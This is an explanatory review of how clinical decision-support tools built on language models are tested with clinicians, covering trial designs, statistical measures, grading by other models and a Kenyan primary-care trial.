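# Testing language-model decision support with clinicians: usefulness, trust and who makes the decision

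## What these tools do, and what it means to test them with clinicians

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician, though regulators add legal conditions to this definition. "Clinician" covers anyone with a licence to diagnose or treat, including doctors, nurse practitioners, and the clinical officers who deliver much of primary care in Kenya and many other countries. In the 1970s, the "expert system" MYCIN used hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's reasoning. Later systems used statistical models, whose output clinicians mostly saw as alerts or scores on a screen. Large language models differ in that clinicians can ask them about almost anything in ordinary words.

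Clinicians have taken up these tools quickly. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinical information, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, which covers 950,000 US clinicians. Just over half of their queries concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment, and many fell outside the asker's specialty. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, more than 80% of 1,692 physicians used some form of AI at work, mainly for documentation and summaries. These figures don't measure whether patients do better, and Anupam Jena, the OpenEvidence study's corresponding author, says that information on this is still limited.

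Testing a tool with clinicians means giving it to the people who would use it and measuring the decisions they make with it. Researchers want to know whether those decisions improve, whether clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice, and whether they still make the decisions themselves.

### How a language model produces advice

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "The child has a fever and a", it might give "cough" a probability of 0.5 and "rash" 0.2, and divide the remaining 0.3 among thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on a very large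 amount of text, and then train it further on human judgements of which answers are good.

Language models usually choose words partly by chance, so the same question can produce different advice each time it is asked. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, advise researchers to run each case several times and to keep the model's version and "temperature" constant. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the word choice is.

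This procedure doesn't check sentences against the patient or a textbook, so models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. A common remedy is retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of guidelines or articles and the model writes its answer from the passages found, with citations. This helps, but *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes audits in which medical models often cited papers that were only loosely relevant or did not fully support the claim.

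### One consultation, and where the advice appears

In an invented case, a clinical officer sees a three-year-old with two days of fever and a cough, whose mother hopes for an antibiotic. After examining the child, the officer thinks a viral infection is likely, which an antibiotic would not treat. But pneumonia is possible, and it would require one.

If she has a chat window, she types a summary and asks what she should consider. The reply lists likely causes and suggests counting the child's breaths, since fast breathing can be a sign of pneumonia. The model cannot take into account anything she leaves out, such as the fact that the child has stopped drinking. Clinicians may also use a chat window for less than it could do. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases and found that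 they mostly used the model to look up facts or confirm a view, often scanning the answer for a single supporting cue.

A clinician using a literature search tool might ask when guidelines recommend antibiotics for a child with fever and cough. The tool returns a summary, with references, about children in general, and she has to decide how it applies to the child she is treating.

With a tool inside the electronic record, the clinician doesn't need to ask a question. As she enters a diagnosis and a prescription for amoxicillin, the software passes her entries to the model and displays its comments beside them. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a tool in Kenya that shows green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns. In this example, a red signal might appear because the note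 contains no breathing rate.

Whichever tool she uses, the clinician makes the decision when she signs the prescription or sends the family home without one. But the tools give advice at different moments, which affects what a study can measure. The record tool comments on a plan she has already typed, so researchers can compare her plan before and after the advice. A chat may begin before she has a plan, in which case researchers can't measure her unaided judgement unless they ask for it first.

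### Why examination scores settle so little

The best-known test of a model's medical knowledge is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and found that leading models scored 84–90% on examination questions but 45–69% on tasks closer to practice. The review's search ended in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so these percentages are out of date.

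An examination score still measures only how well a model answers a prepared question. The question supplies the findings that matter, in medical language, and one of the listed answers is always right. In a consultation, someone has to draw the findings out of, say, a frightened parent, choose which to type, then read the model's answer and decide whether to believe it. The score may overstate the model's ability even on prepared questions, because published ones can end up in the training text.

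Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy can be lost in those outer steps. They gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, some of whom had a language model to consult while the others used whatever they liked, usually an internet search. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the people without them. The transcripts suggest that accuracy was lost both during the conversations and afterwards. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. A relevant condition came up in only about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, and even then users often left it out of their final answer. The models' scores on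 MedQA questions on matching topics did not predict how well their users would do. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Tests with simulated users predicted the results little better.

These participants were members of the public using models from 2024. A clinician describes a case better and recognises a good suggestion more often, so the loss should be smaller. Examination scores don't measure how much smaller, so studies with clinicians need to measure it.

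### Three comparisons

Most studies in this field compare two of three conditions: the clinician alone, the clinician with the tool, and the tool alone. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trio-condition comparison in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic cases, includes all three. Clinicians using their usual resources averaged 75% accuracy. When they also had a language model built to present its own assessment alongside theirs, they averaged 82% if the clinician went first and 85% if the model did. The model alone scored 90%.

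The gap between the unassisted clinicians' 75% and the assisted clinicians' 82–85% measures clinical utility, which is the difference a tool makes to decisions, patients, time or cost when clinicians use it, compared with the same care without it. The gap between the assisted clinicians and the model's 90% reflects how much of the model's ability reached the final answer, but in this trial it was too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing 75% with 90% shows how clinicians and the model each perform on written cases. It is weak evidence about the clinic, where somebody must examine the patient and write up the case before the model can use it.

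The tool's own score doesn't determine how accurate a clinician will be with it either, because that also depends on which cases each gets wrong and when the clinician follows the tool. Suppose that over 100 cases a clinician alone gets 75 right and a tool alone gets 90. A clinician who always copies the tool gets 90 right, and one who ignores it gets 75. If the tool's ten errors are all on cases the clinician had right, a clinician who always chose the better answer would get all 100 right, while one who followed the tool only when it was wrong would get 65.

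### Kinds of study

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used examination-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 of the studies using real patient data were prospective randomised trials.

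The cheapest way to test these tools beyond examinations is to have experts rate their outputs. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 507 written cases from five models and from Kenyan clinicians, and had panels of physicians score them for accuracy, safety, fit with local conditions and other qualities. A rating study can show whether the written advice is good, but not how it affects decisions, because nobody acts on it.

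In a simulated-case study, clinicians work through written or acted patient cases (also called vignettes), some with the tool and some without. Researchers can give every participant the same case, with a correct answer that experts agreed on beforehand. They can also deliberately supply wrong advice, which would be hard to justify with real patients. This design can show whether the tool changes what clinicians decide in these cases, but it leaves out the waiting patients, interruptions and consequences of real practice.

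Hospitals can study these tools by observing them in clinics. A hospital can begin by running the software on live cases without showing clinicians the output, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) calls silent deployment. Once clinicians see the output, the system can log what they accept, edit or override and how long they take. These records show how clinicians use a tool, but they are a poor guide to whether it helps patients, because the clinicians who choose to use it, or the cases they use it for, may differ from the rest.

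That last question calls for a randomised trial in ordinary care. These trials are slow, so the model may be out of date by the time the results appear, and they need many patients because serious harm is rare in primary care. Few have been done. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. They judged the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, and called for trials in real workflows.

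### How to read a trial result

Suppose 200 clinicians each see one feverish child who does not need an antibiotic. A computer randomly assigns 100 clinicians to work with the tool and 100 to work without it. These two groups are called the arms of the trial. Random assignment spreads careful clinicians and easy cases about equally between the arms, so a difference in results beyond what chance would produce is due to the tool.

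Blinding means keeping people unaware of who is in which arm of the trial. Clinicians cannot be blinded because they can see whether they have the tool. The experts who judge each prescription should not know which arm it came from, because their opinion of AI may affect their ratings.

Suppose 40 of 100 clinicians without the tool prescribe an antibiotic, compared with 30 of 100 with it. That is a difference of 10 percentage points, or a relative fall of 25%, because 10 is a quarter of 40. Headlines may use either figure, so it helps to check which one is being reported.

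Medical papers often report an odds ratio instead. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it does not. The odds of a prescription are 30 to 70, or 0.43, with the tool and 40 to 60, or 0.67, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.64. A value of 1 would mean no difference. Prescriptions fell by 25%, not the 36% that an odds ratio of 0.64 might suggest. The two measures nearly agree only when the event is rare. If prescriptions fell from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, the odds ratio would be 0.49, a 51% fall in the odds, while prescriptions would have fallen by 50%.

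A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the invented trial, the interval runs from 23 percentage points fewer prescriptions to 3 points more, so the data fit a large benefit, no effect or a slight harm. With 1,000 clinicians in each arm and the same percentages, it would run from about 14 points fewer to 6 points fewer, which would exclude no effect.

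The same reading applies to a real trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it, with an interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and does not show that the two arms are equivalent.

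A clinician who treats many patients may learn something from the tool with one patient and apply it to a later patient without the tool. Researchers therefore often randomise clinicians and keep each in one arm throughout, as Agweyu and colleagues did. One clinician's patients tend to have similar outcomes, so a thousand patients spread over ten clinicians provide less information than a thousand patients who each have a different clinician.

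### What "human in the loop" can mean

Developers and health systems often say their tools have a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea to three fields. In aviation, the human's role is to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it is to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, it is to give feedback that developers use for further training. In medicine, the phrase covers arrangements in which the clinician's work varies widely, as the example of the feverish child shows.

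| Arrangement | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Answers a question about the child | Examines the child, asks, decides and prescribes |
| Unprompted comment | Flags the antibiotic as the clinician enters it | Keeps, changes or drops a plan already made |
| Queue for sign-off | Questions the mother, then drafts a diagnosis and a prescription | Reviews each draft, edits it and authorises it before the family receives it |
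| Review afterwards | Sends the advice or starts the action | Checks all or some of the cases later |

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of the queue. A conversational system takes the patient's history but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or treatment plan. A physician later opens the case, makes any edits and authorises the advice. The paper calls this "asynchronous oversight". Poursoltan and colleagues also use "asynchronous", but for what they call human *on* the loop, in which the software acts first and staff look afterwards. Because the word can mean a check either before or after anything reaches the patient, readers have to look for the timing in a study's methods.

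A clinician who asks for advice has usually met the patient and formed a view. One who reviews a queue of drafts may know the patient only from the software's account. If the software never asked whether a sick child was drinking, she can't tell from the draft that the question was missed. Her approval is also hard to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a draft may pass with few edits because it was accurate or because the reviewer barely looked. Treating the reviewer as the standard of truth is risky, because reviewers make mistakes too. In a study that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, of software that extracted quality measures from hospital records, human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the software and the staff. They recommend independent adjudication of such disagreements, to separate the software's mistakes from the reviewer's.

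## Clinical utility, and how simulated cases measure it

Clinical utility is the difference a tool makes compared with the same care without it, so a claim of utility has to specify the care used for comparison. For example, a tool may help a clinician who has no reference books but add nothing for one who already searches the guidelines.

Model accuracy is the share of cases in which the tool's own output is right. A very accurate tool can have no utility if nobody reads its advice or if clinicians already know what it tells them. Ease of use is how little effort a tool takes, and satisfaction is how clinicians feel about it. Both affect whether clinicians keep using the tool, but neither shows that care has improved. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, asked 42 orthopaedic physicians to rate a language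 model after diagnosing cases with its help. The ratings were high but had almost no relation to how much each physician's accuracy had improved, with a correlation of −0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1.

If clinicians love a tool that summarises guidelines but prescribe the same drugs, order the same tests and take just as long, the tool has no clinical utility by this definition. Making clinicians less likely to quit would still be a benefit, but researchers would have to count resignations to detect it.

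Another tool might improve notes but not treatment. It has clinical utility only if someone reads the better notes and acts on them, for example if the next clinician avoids repeating a test. Researchers will see that benefit only if they follow the patient to the next visit. Simulated cases have a similar weakness because markers grade written answers. A tool that helps clinicians write fuller answers can raise their scores without changing what they would do for a patient.

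When a tool saves time but adds rare errors, its benefit and harm are measured in different units. If it saves two minutes per patient and causes one serious mistake in every 5,000 patients, then over 50,000 patients it saves about 1,700 hours and causes ten serious mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what clinicians do with the hours and how bad the mistakes are, so researchers should report time saved and mistakes separately. A small trial would probably detect the time saved and miss the mistakes. Even if no mistake occurs among 300 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the mistake rate still extends to about 1 in 100.

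### How a simulated-case study works

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the best-known study of this kind, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or their usual resources alone, and gave each physician an hour to complete up to six cases.

**Choosing the cases.** The researchers started with 105 cases based on real patients and used in an earlier study of diagnostic software. The cases had never been public, so they were not in GPT-4's training text. Four physicians agreed on six, leaving out simple cases and extremely rare diseases. They also replaced terms that would give the diagnosis away, changing "livedo reticularis" to a purple, red, lacy rash. The cases were harder than most that a generalist sees, so a tool that helps with them may help less in an ordinary clinic.

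**Writing the rubric.** A rubric lists what markers should look for and how many points each item earns. For each case, the physicians wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Markers gave one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to two for the findings in its favour and up to two for the findings against it. They also gave up to two points for the final diagnosis and up to two for the next steps as a whole, for a maximum of 19. Because the final diagnosis counted for only about a tenth of the score, the trial's main result mostly reflects the quality of written reasoning.

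Questions about treatment often have several acceptable answers, which makes a rubric harder to write. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial of management decisions. Five people agreed on the rubric for each case through a modified Delphi process, in which experts revise a draft over several rounds. In one case, a 72-year-old develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, after gallbladder surgery. An answer could earn up to 23 points for the first tests, the decision about blood thinners and the plan for follow-up. One sample answer scored 21 and another scored 8. Because the rubrics included everything the experts considered reasonable, 40% is not a failing score.

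**Blinded marking.** In both trials, two markers scored each answer independently, without knowing whether the physician had used GPT-4. The researchers also mixed in answers that GPT-4 had produced by itself. If two scores differed by more than 10%, the markers met to discuss them. This blinding can fail if markers recognise text pasted from a chatbot.

**Checking agreement.** Two markers will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers report kappa, which corrects for chance:

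kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two markers agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If they agree on 80% of answers and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Weighted kappa, which also gives some credit for near misses, was 0.66 in the diagnostic trial and 0.80 in the management trial, where it ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 between cases. High agreement shows that markers apply the rubric in the same way, but not that a higher score means better care. Nobody had tested the management rubrics outside that study.

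**Analysing many answers from one clinician.** The 50 physicians in the diagnostic trial completed 244 cases, but these carry less information than 244 independent cases would, because a strong physician tends to do well on every case. The intraclass correlation, *r*, measures this tendency as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between physicians. If each clinician answers *m* cases, the equivalent number of independent cases is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Goh and colleagues planned for an *r* between 0.05 and 0.15. With about five cases per physician, the 244 cases are then equivalent to roughly 150 to 200 independent ones.

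They analysed the scores with a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that accounts for differences in physicians' skill and the difficulty of cases. This keeps them from overstating the certainty of their results, but it can't make up for a narrow choice of cases. Testing another 500 physicians on the same six cases would reveal little about other diseases.

### What the two GPT-4 trials found

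In the diagnostic trial, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). The researchers designed the trial to detect an 8-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Physicians with GPT-4 spent 82 seconds less per case, but the interval ran from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more.

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, 16 points higher than the physicians without it (interval 2 to 30). The researchers pasted in each complete case with a prompt they had refined, and ran each case three times. The physicians had to write their own prompts. Goh and colleagues suggested that poor prompting might explain why access to GPT-4 helped so little. Other proposed explanations are that physicians stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial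 tested none of these.

In the management trial, 92 physicians worked through five cases in stages and could not change earlier answers. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it averaged 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. The physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.

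Longer answers tended to score higher in this trial. When the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage shrank to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may go too far, since an answer can be longer because it contains more good ideas. A more serious problem is that the scoring did not deduct points for wrong suggestions, so a physician could add a harmful step to a good list and keep the full score. One blinded reviewer therefore rated the harm each response might cause, and judged it potentially severe in 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

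*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the two trials may differ because of the task, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the model. Neither trial can separate these explanations. Both are now best read as a historical record of what physicians with little training did with GPT-4 between November 2023 and April 2024.

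### Parallel groups, crossover, and before-and-after designs

Both trials used parallel groups, meaning each physician worked in only one arm. Clinicians vary a lot in skill, and this variation can hide a modest effect unless such a trial includes many of them.

In a crossover trial, each clinician works both with and without the tool, in random order. Researchers can compare each clinician's results with and without the tool, so they need fewer clinicians. But clinicians who start with the tool may learn something that improves their later unassisted work, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. To limit this carryover, researchers can use different cases in the two periods and leave a gap between them (a washout). They can also check for it by analyzing the first period alone, before anyone has switched. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology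 Interpretation* (2026) includes this check in a trial of a model that reads images of lung tissue. The odds ratio for a correct diagnosis with AI was 2.31 over the full trial and 2.48 in the first period, so carryover made little difference.

In a before-and-after study, clinicians answer a case, see the advice and answer again. Li and colleagues had 27 mid-career and 15 senior physicians diagnose 40 rare diseases from written descriptions. Later the same day, they diagnosed the same cases with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% in the mid-career group and from 59% to 83% in the senior group.

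Every physician improved, and gains of about 25 points seem too large to come from a second look alone. But the study can't show how much of the gain came from the second look. By the second round, the physicians had already seen every case and knew which ones they had found difficult. There was no washout period, and no group answered the cases twice without the model. The physicians also could not consult books or websites in either round, so the study did not test whether the model would help more than an ordinary search.

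In a kidney-disease trial by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, the measured benefit of AI depended on the comparison used. In one arm, 53 clinicians recorded their own diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise. The other 44 clinicians worked without AI. In the first arm, the share of answers with the right diagnosis among the top three rose from 25.4% to 57.5%, a gain of 32 points. The clinicians without AI scored 37.2%, so the difference between the arms was only 20 points. The clinicians expecting advice did worse on their first answers than those working without AI. This may be partly chance, but people may also try less hard when they know help is coming.

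Recording clinicians' answers before they see the advice is still valuable, because it shows individual changes that an average doesn't. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing a model's advice. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 answers. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. A parallel-group trial that collects only final answers would show the net gain but not those 23 errors. Bentegeac and colleagues combined the two approaches, which gives a fair estimate of the benefit and a record of who changed their mind.

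### What newer trials add

The newer trials mostly find larger benefits than the GPT-4 diagnostic trial did. Better models are one likely reason, but some of the newer trials also gave unassisted clinicians fewer resources. In the GPT-4 trial, Goh and colleagues let unassisted physicians search the web and use medical references. Unassisted clinicians in the kidney trial had neither, so any reference source might have produced part of the 20-point gain. However, *From Tool to Teammate* allowed the usual resources and still found gains of 7 to 10 points.

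Most simulated cases present the facts in writing, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) required physicians to gather them. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, who answered only what they were asked. In a random selection of consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The right diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The physician's first choice was right in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 48% without it, but this result was inconclusive. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

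This is closer to practice than a written case, but the cases were deliberately difficult and the physicians again had no other references. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Each physician worked both with and without the assistant, so some carryover is possible.

### When the pair beats both

Complementarity means that a clinician and a tool together do better than either alone. It is a stricter test than utility. A tool that raises clinicians' scores from 60% to 80% has utility, but if the tool scores 90% by itself, the pair is not complementary.

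Pairs have often fallen short of this standard, even when the tool clearly helped. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 60 treatment cases to test a model trained for liver cancer. The model helped residents, who are still in specialist training. Attending physicians, who have finished that training, chose the right first treatment slightly less often with the model than without it, although their average time per decision fell from 59 to 27 seconds.

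| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Li and colleagues, senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% |
| Cui and colleagues, residents | 63.3% | 73.0% | 79.2% |
| Cui and colleagues, attending physicians | 66.7% | 63.2% | 79.2% |

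The studies use different scoring, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Some differences between the last two columns, including the one in the 2025 trial, are small enough to be due to chance.

A clinician using the tool gets more cases right than the tool alone only if the clinician corrects more of its answers than they change from right to wrong. A strong tool makes few mistakes, so the clinician has few answers to correct and many right answers that they could change to wrong ones.

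In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the clinician's first answer was wrong. The clinicians corrected their answers in 85 of these cases and remained wrong in 93. To beat GPT-5, they would have had to be right in more than 93 cases where it was wrong. GPT-5 was wrong in fewer than a quarter of all cases, so it probably did not make that many mistakes. Clinicians could only have outperformed a model this strong by accepting far more of its correct advice. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that clinicians' ability to recognise a good suggestion may now limit results more than the model's accuracy does.

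For a physician and a model to do better together than either does alone, they also need to make different mistakes. In the orthopaedic study, Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in four of the 40 cases, and most physicians had missed the same four on their own. One was asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a rare bone disease that narrows the chest. Claude put another diagnosis first but included the right one in its list of alternatives. After reading the list, most senior physicians chose correctly, although neither they nor Claude had done so alone.

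People using a model have occasionally outperformed both unaided people and the model alone across a whole study. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial in which 68 students each worked through three cases. Students with GPT-4o and traditional resources put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those with traditional resources only. They also did better than the model alone, though three cases are a narrow basis for that comparison, and results from students may not apply to clinicians.

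### Does the clinician add nothing?

Results like those in the table invite the following argument:

1. On written cases, the model alone scores higher than clinicians, with or without its help.
2. The scores measure how good the decisions are.
3. In practice, the model would have the same information to work with.
4. So the clinician adds nothing to the decision, and may make it worse.

The evidence that models score higher than unassisted clinicians is strong and getting stronger. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), physicians averaged 66.9 out of 100 for their choice of tests in primary care cases, while Anthropic's Opus averaged 90.3. For initial treatment, the scores were 61.2 and 86.6. This study did not test clinicians working with a model, and the student trial shows that a person working with a model can score higher than the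 model alone.

The claim that the scores measure good decisions is weaker. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the opening words of cases and scored its answers with the original rubrics. GPT-5 needed no more than the first 50 tokens to earn at least 80% of the points on all four diagnostic cases taken from the 2024 trial, and on four of five questions from the 2025 management cases. On a separate set of hospital case reports, GPT-5 used the first 50 tokens to list ten possible diagnoses, which included the right one in 42% of cases and ranked it first in 12%. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the rubrics may reward good guesses and that the management questions may contain the key details. Another model did the scoring, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a model can evidently earn a high score without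 weighing all the evidence in a case.

The assumption about information is the weakest, because cases with rubrics, like examination questions, present facts that have already been gathered. "The model alone" therefore means the model after clinicians have examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided which findings belong in the summary. Bentegeac and colleagues say something similar about their own cases, which gave selected information centred on a single diagnosis, whereas real records are scattered and full of irrelevant detail.

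This reply would no longer apply to problems that need no physical examination if AI systems took patients' histories as well as clinicians do. Some systems already take the history themselves, including the one in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The reply also shows only that somebody must examine the patient, not that the same person should overrule the model once the facts are in. On written cases with complete facts, clinicians who had a strong model's advice have usually rejected more of its right answers than they have corrected wrong ones. To test the whole argument, researchers would need a trial in which the model and the clinician each start with a patient rather than a summary.

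### Marking by another model

Physicians' time is expensive, so many researchers now give a language model the case and the rubric and ask it to score the answer. This method is often called "LLM-as-a-judge".

Buckley and colleagues tested language models as graders on 9,217 scores by physicians, including scores from both of the trials by Goh and colleagues. On the 2024 diagnostic cases, they counted two scores as agreeing if they differed by no more than 10% of the scale. Physicians agreed with each other on 67% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians on 68%, but GPT-5 agreed with them on only 30% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 28%. The physicians gave the answers an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave the same answers an average of 59% and Claude 57%. On the 2025 management cases, the best model agreed with the physicians on 84% of scores, while the physicians agreed with each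 other on 95%.

No model was consistently strict or lenient. Claude gave lower scores than physicians on the hospital case reports and higher ones on emergency cases. So researchers can't correct a grader by adding a fixed number of points, and a grader that works for one task may fail on another.

Model graders' agreement with clinicians can also depend on the criterion. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues that compared five model graders with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best grader matched the clinicians on only some of them, and combining several graders helped little. Bokov and colleagues therefore used physicians' ratings to adjust their own grader's instructions for each criterion separately.

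Training a grader on physicians' scores seems to work better than giving it the rubric alone. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open model on 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on the 2024 diagnostic cases rose from 46% to 61%, and it reproduced the main findings of five published studies comparing models with physicians. It also learned the scoring habits of the physicians who supplied the scores, including any tendency to overrate confident prose.

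A grader that is too strict with everyone lowers scores in both arms of a trial and may leave the difference between them intact. The greater danger is a grader that favours something more common in one arm, such as long answers or a particular model's style. McKinney and colleagues advise using a grader from a different model family than the tool, because models can favour their own family's output. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic sign of this bias in three leading models. McKinney and colleagues also recommend keeping the same grader throughout and having people mark a sample of the answers. The sample should include answers from both arms so that researchers can check whether the grader is equally accurate in each.

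## Measuring usefulness with real patients

Studies with real patients can test whether a clinician's answer leads to a treatment that works, whereas a simulated case ends once the clinician writes the answer. Researchers can measure a tool's effect on the clinician's notes, the quality of decisions, the patient's health and the cost of care. Better notes matter mainly because they can lead to better decisions, which matter because they may help patients recover sooner or reduce the cost of care.

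Effects usually shrink as measurement moves from clinicians' notes to treatment to patient outcomes. In an invented example, a tool leads clinicians to write better notes for 300 of every 1,000 patients. Most of those notes record a treatment the clinician would have chosen anyway, so treatment improves for only 70 patients. Most of the 70 would have recovered on the original treatment, and some never take the new medicine, so five of the 1,000 patients avoid a bad outcome because of the tool.

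The loss is especially large in primary care. Alastair Denniston, an investigator on the Kenyan trial described below, explains in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, 2026) that many patients have conditions that clear up with little treatment, so even much better reasoning may barely change their outcomes.

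Clinicians also leave some of the tool's advice unused, and some of that advice is harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool in the same Kenyan clinics. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. In 118 encounters, the final note fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version, but in 67 the final note contained harmful advice from the tool.

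### The Penda Health trial

Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues tested Penda's colour-coded record tool, which runs on GPT-4o, in 16 of these clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the record system with the tool and 51 to use the same system without it.

The officers could ignore the advice, and the researchers offered no reward for following it. The officers did not always follow even the most serious warnings. Trials like this are called pragmatic because they measure what happens when a clinic switches a tool on, whether or not everyone uses it as intended.

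Research assistants enrolled 9,691 patients, excluding emergencies and planned visits such as vaccinations. They phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which arm each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two family physicians from a panel of six independently judged each reported event without knowing the patient's arm, and a third settled disagreements.

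A composite outcome combines several kinds of event. This gives researchers more events to analyze, but a return visit for a lingering cough counts as much as a death. The analysis included 196 treatment failures and only 31 deaths or hospital admissions, so most of the failures were less serious.

### Randomising clinicians instead of patients

A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole groups of patients to an arm together. Here, each group was the patients of one officer. Keeping each officer in one arm limits contamination, which happens when what officers learn from the tool affects the care of patients who are meant to go without it, making the two arms look too alike.

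But officers in the same clinic talk to each other, so some contamination remains. In an earlier study at Penda, one clinician said the tool's effect on notes had spread to colleagues who did not have it. During the trial, a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access, which Agweyu and colleagues recorded as 45 protocol violations.

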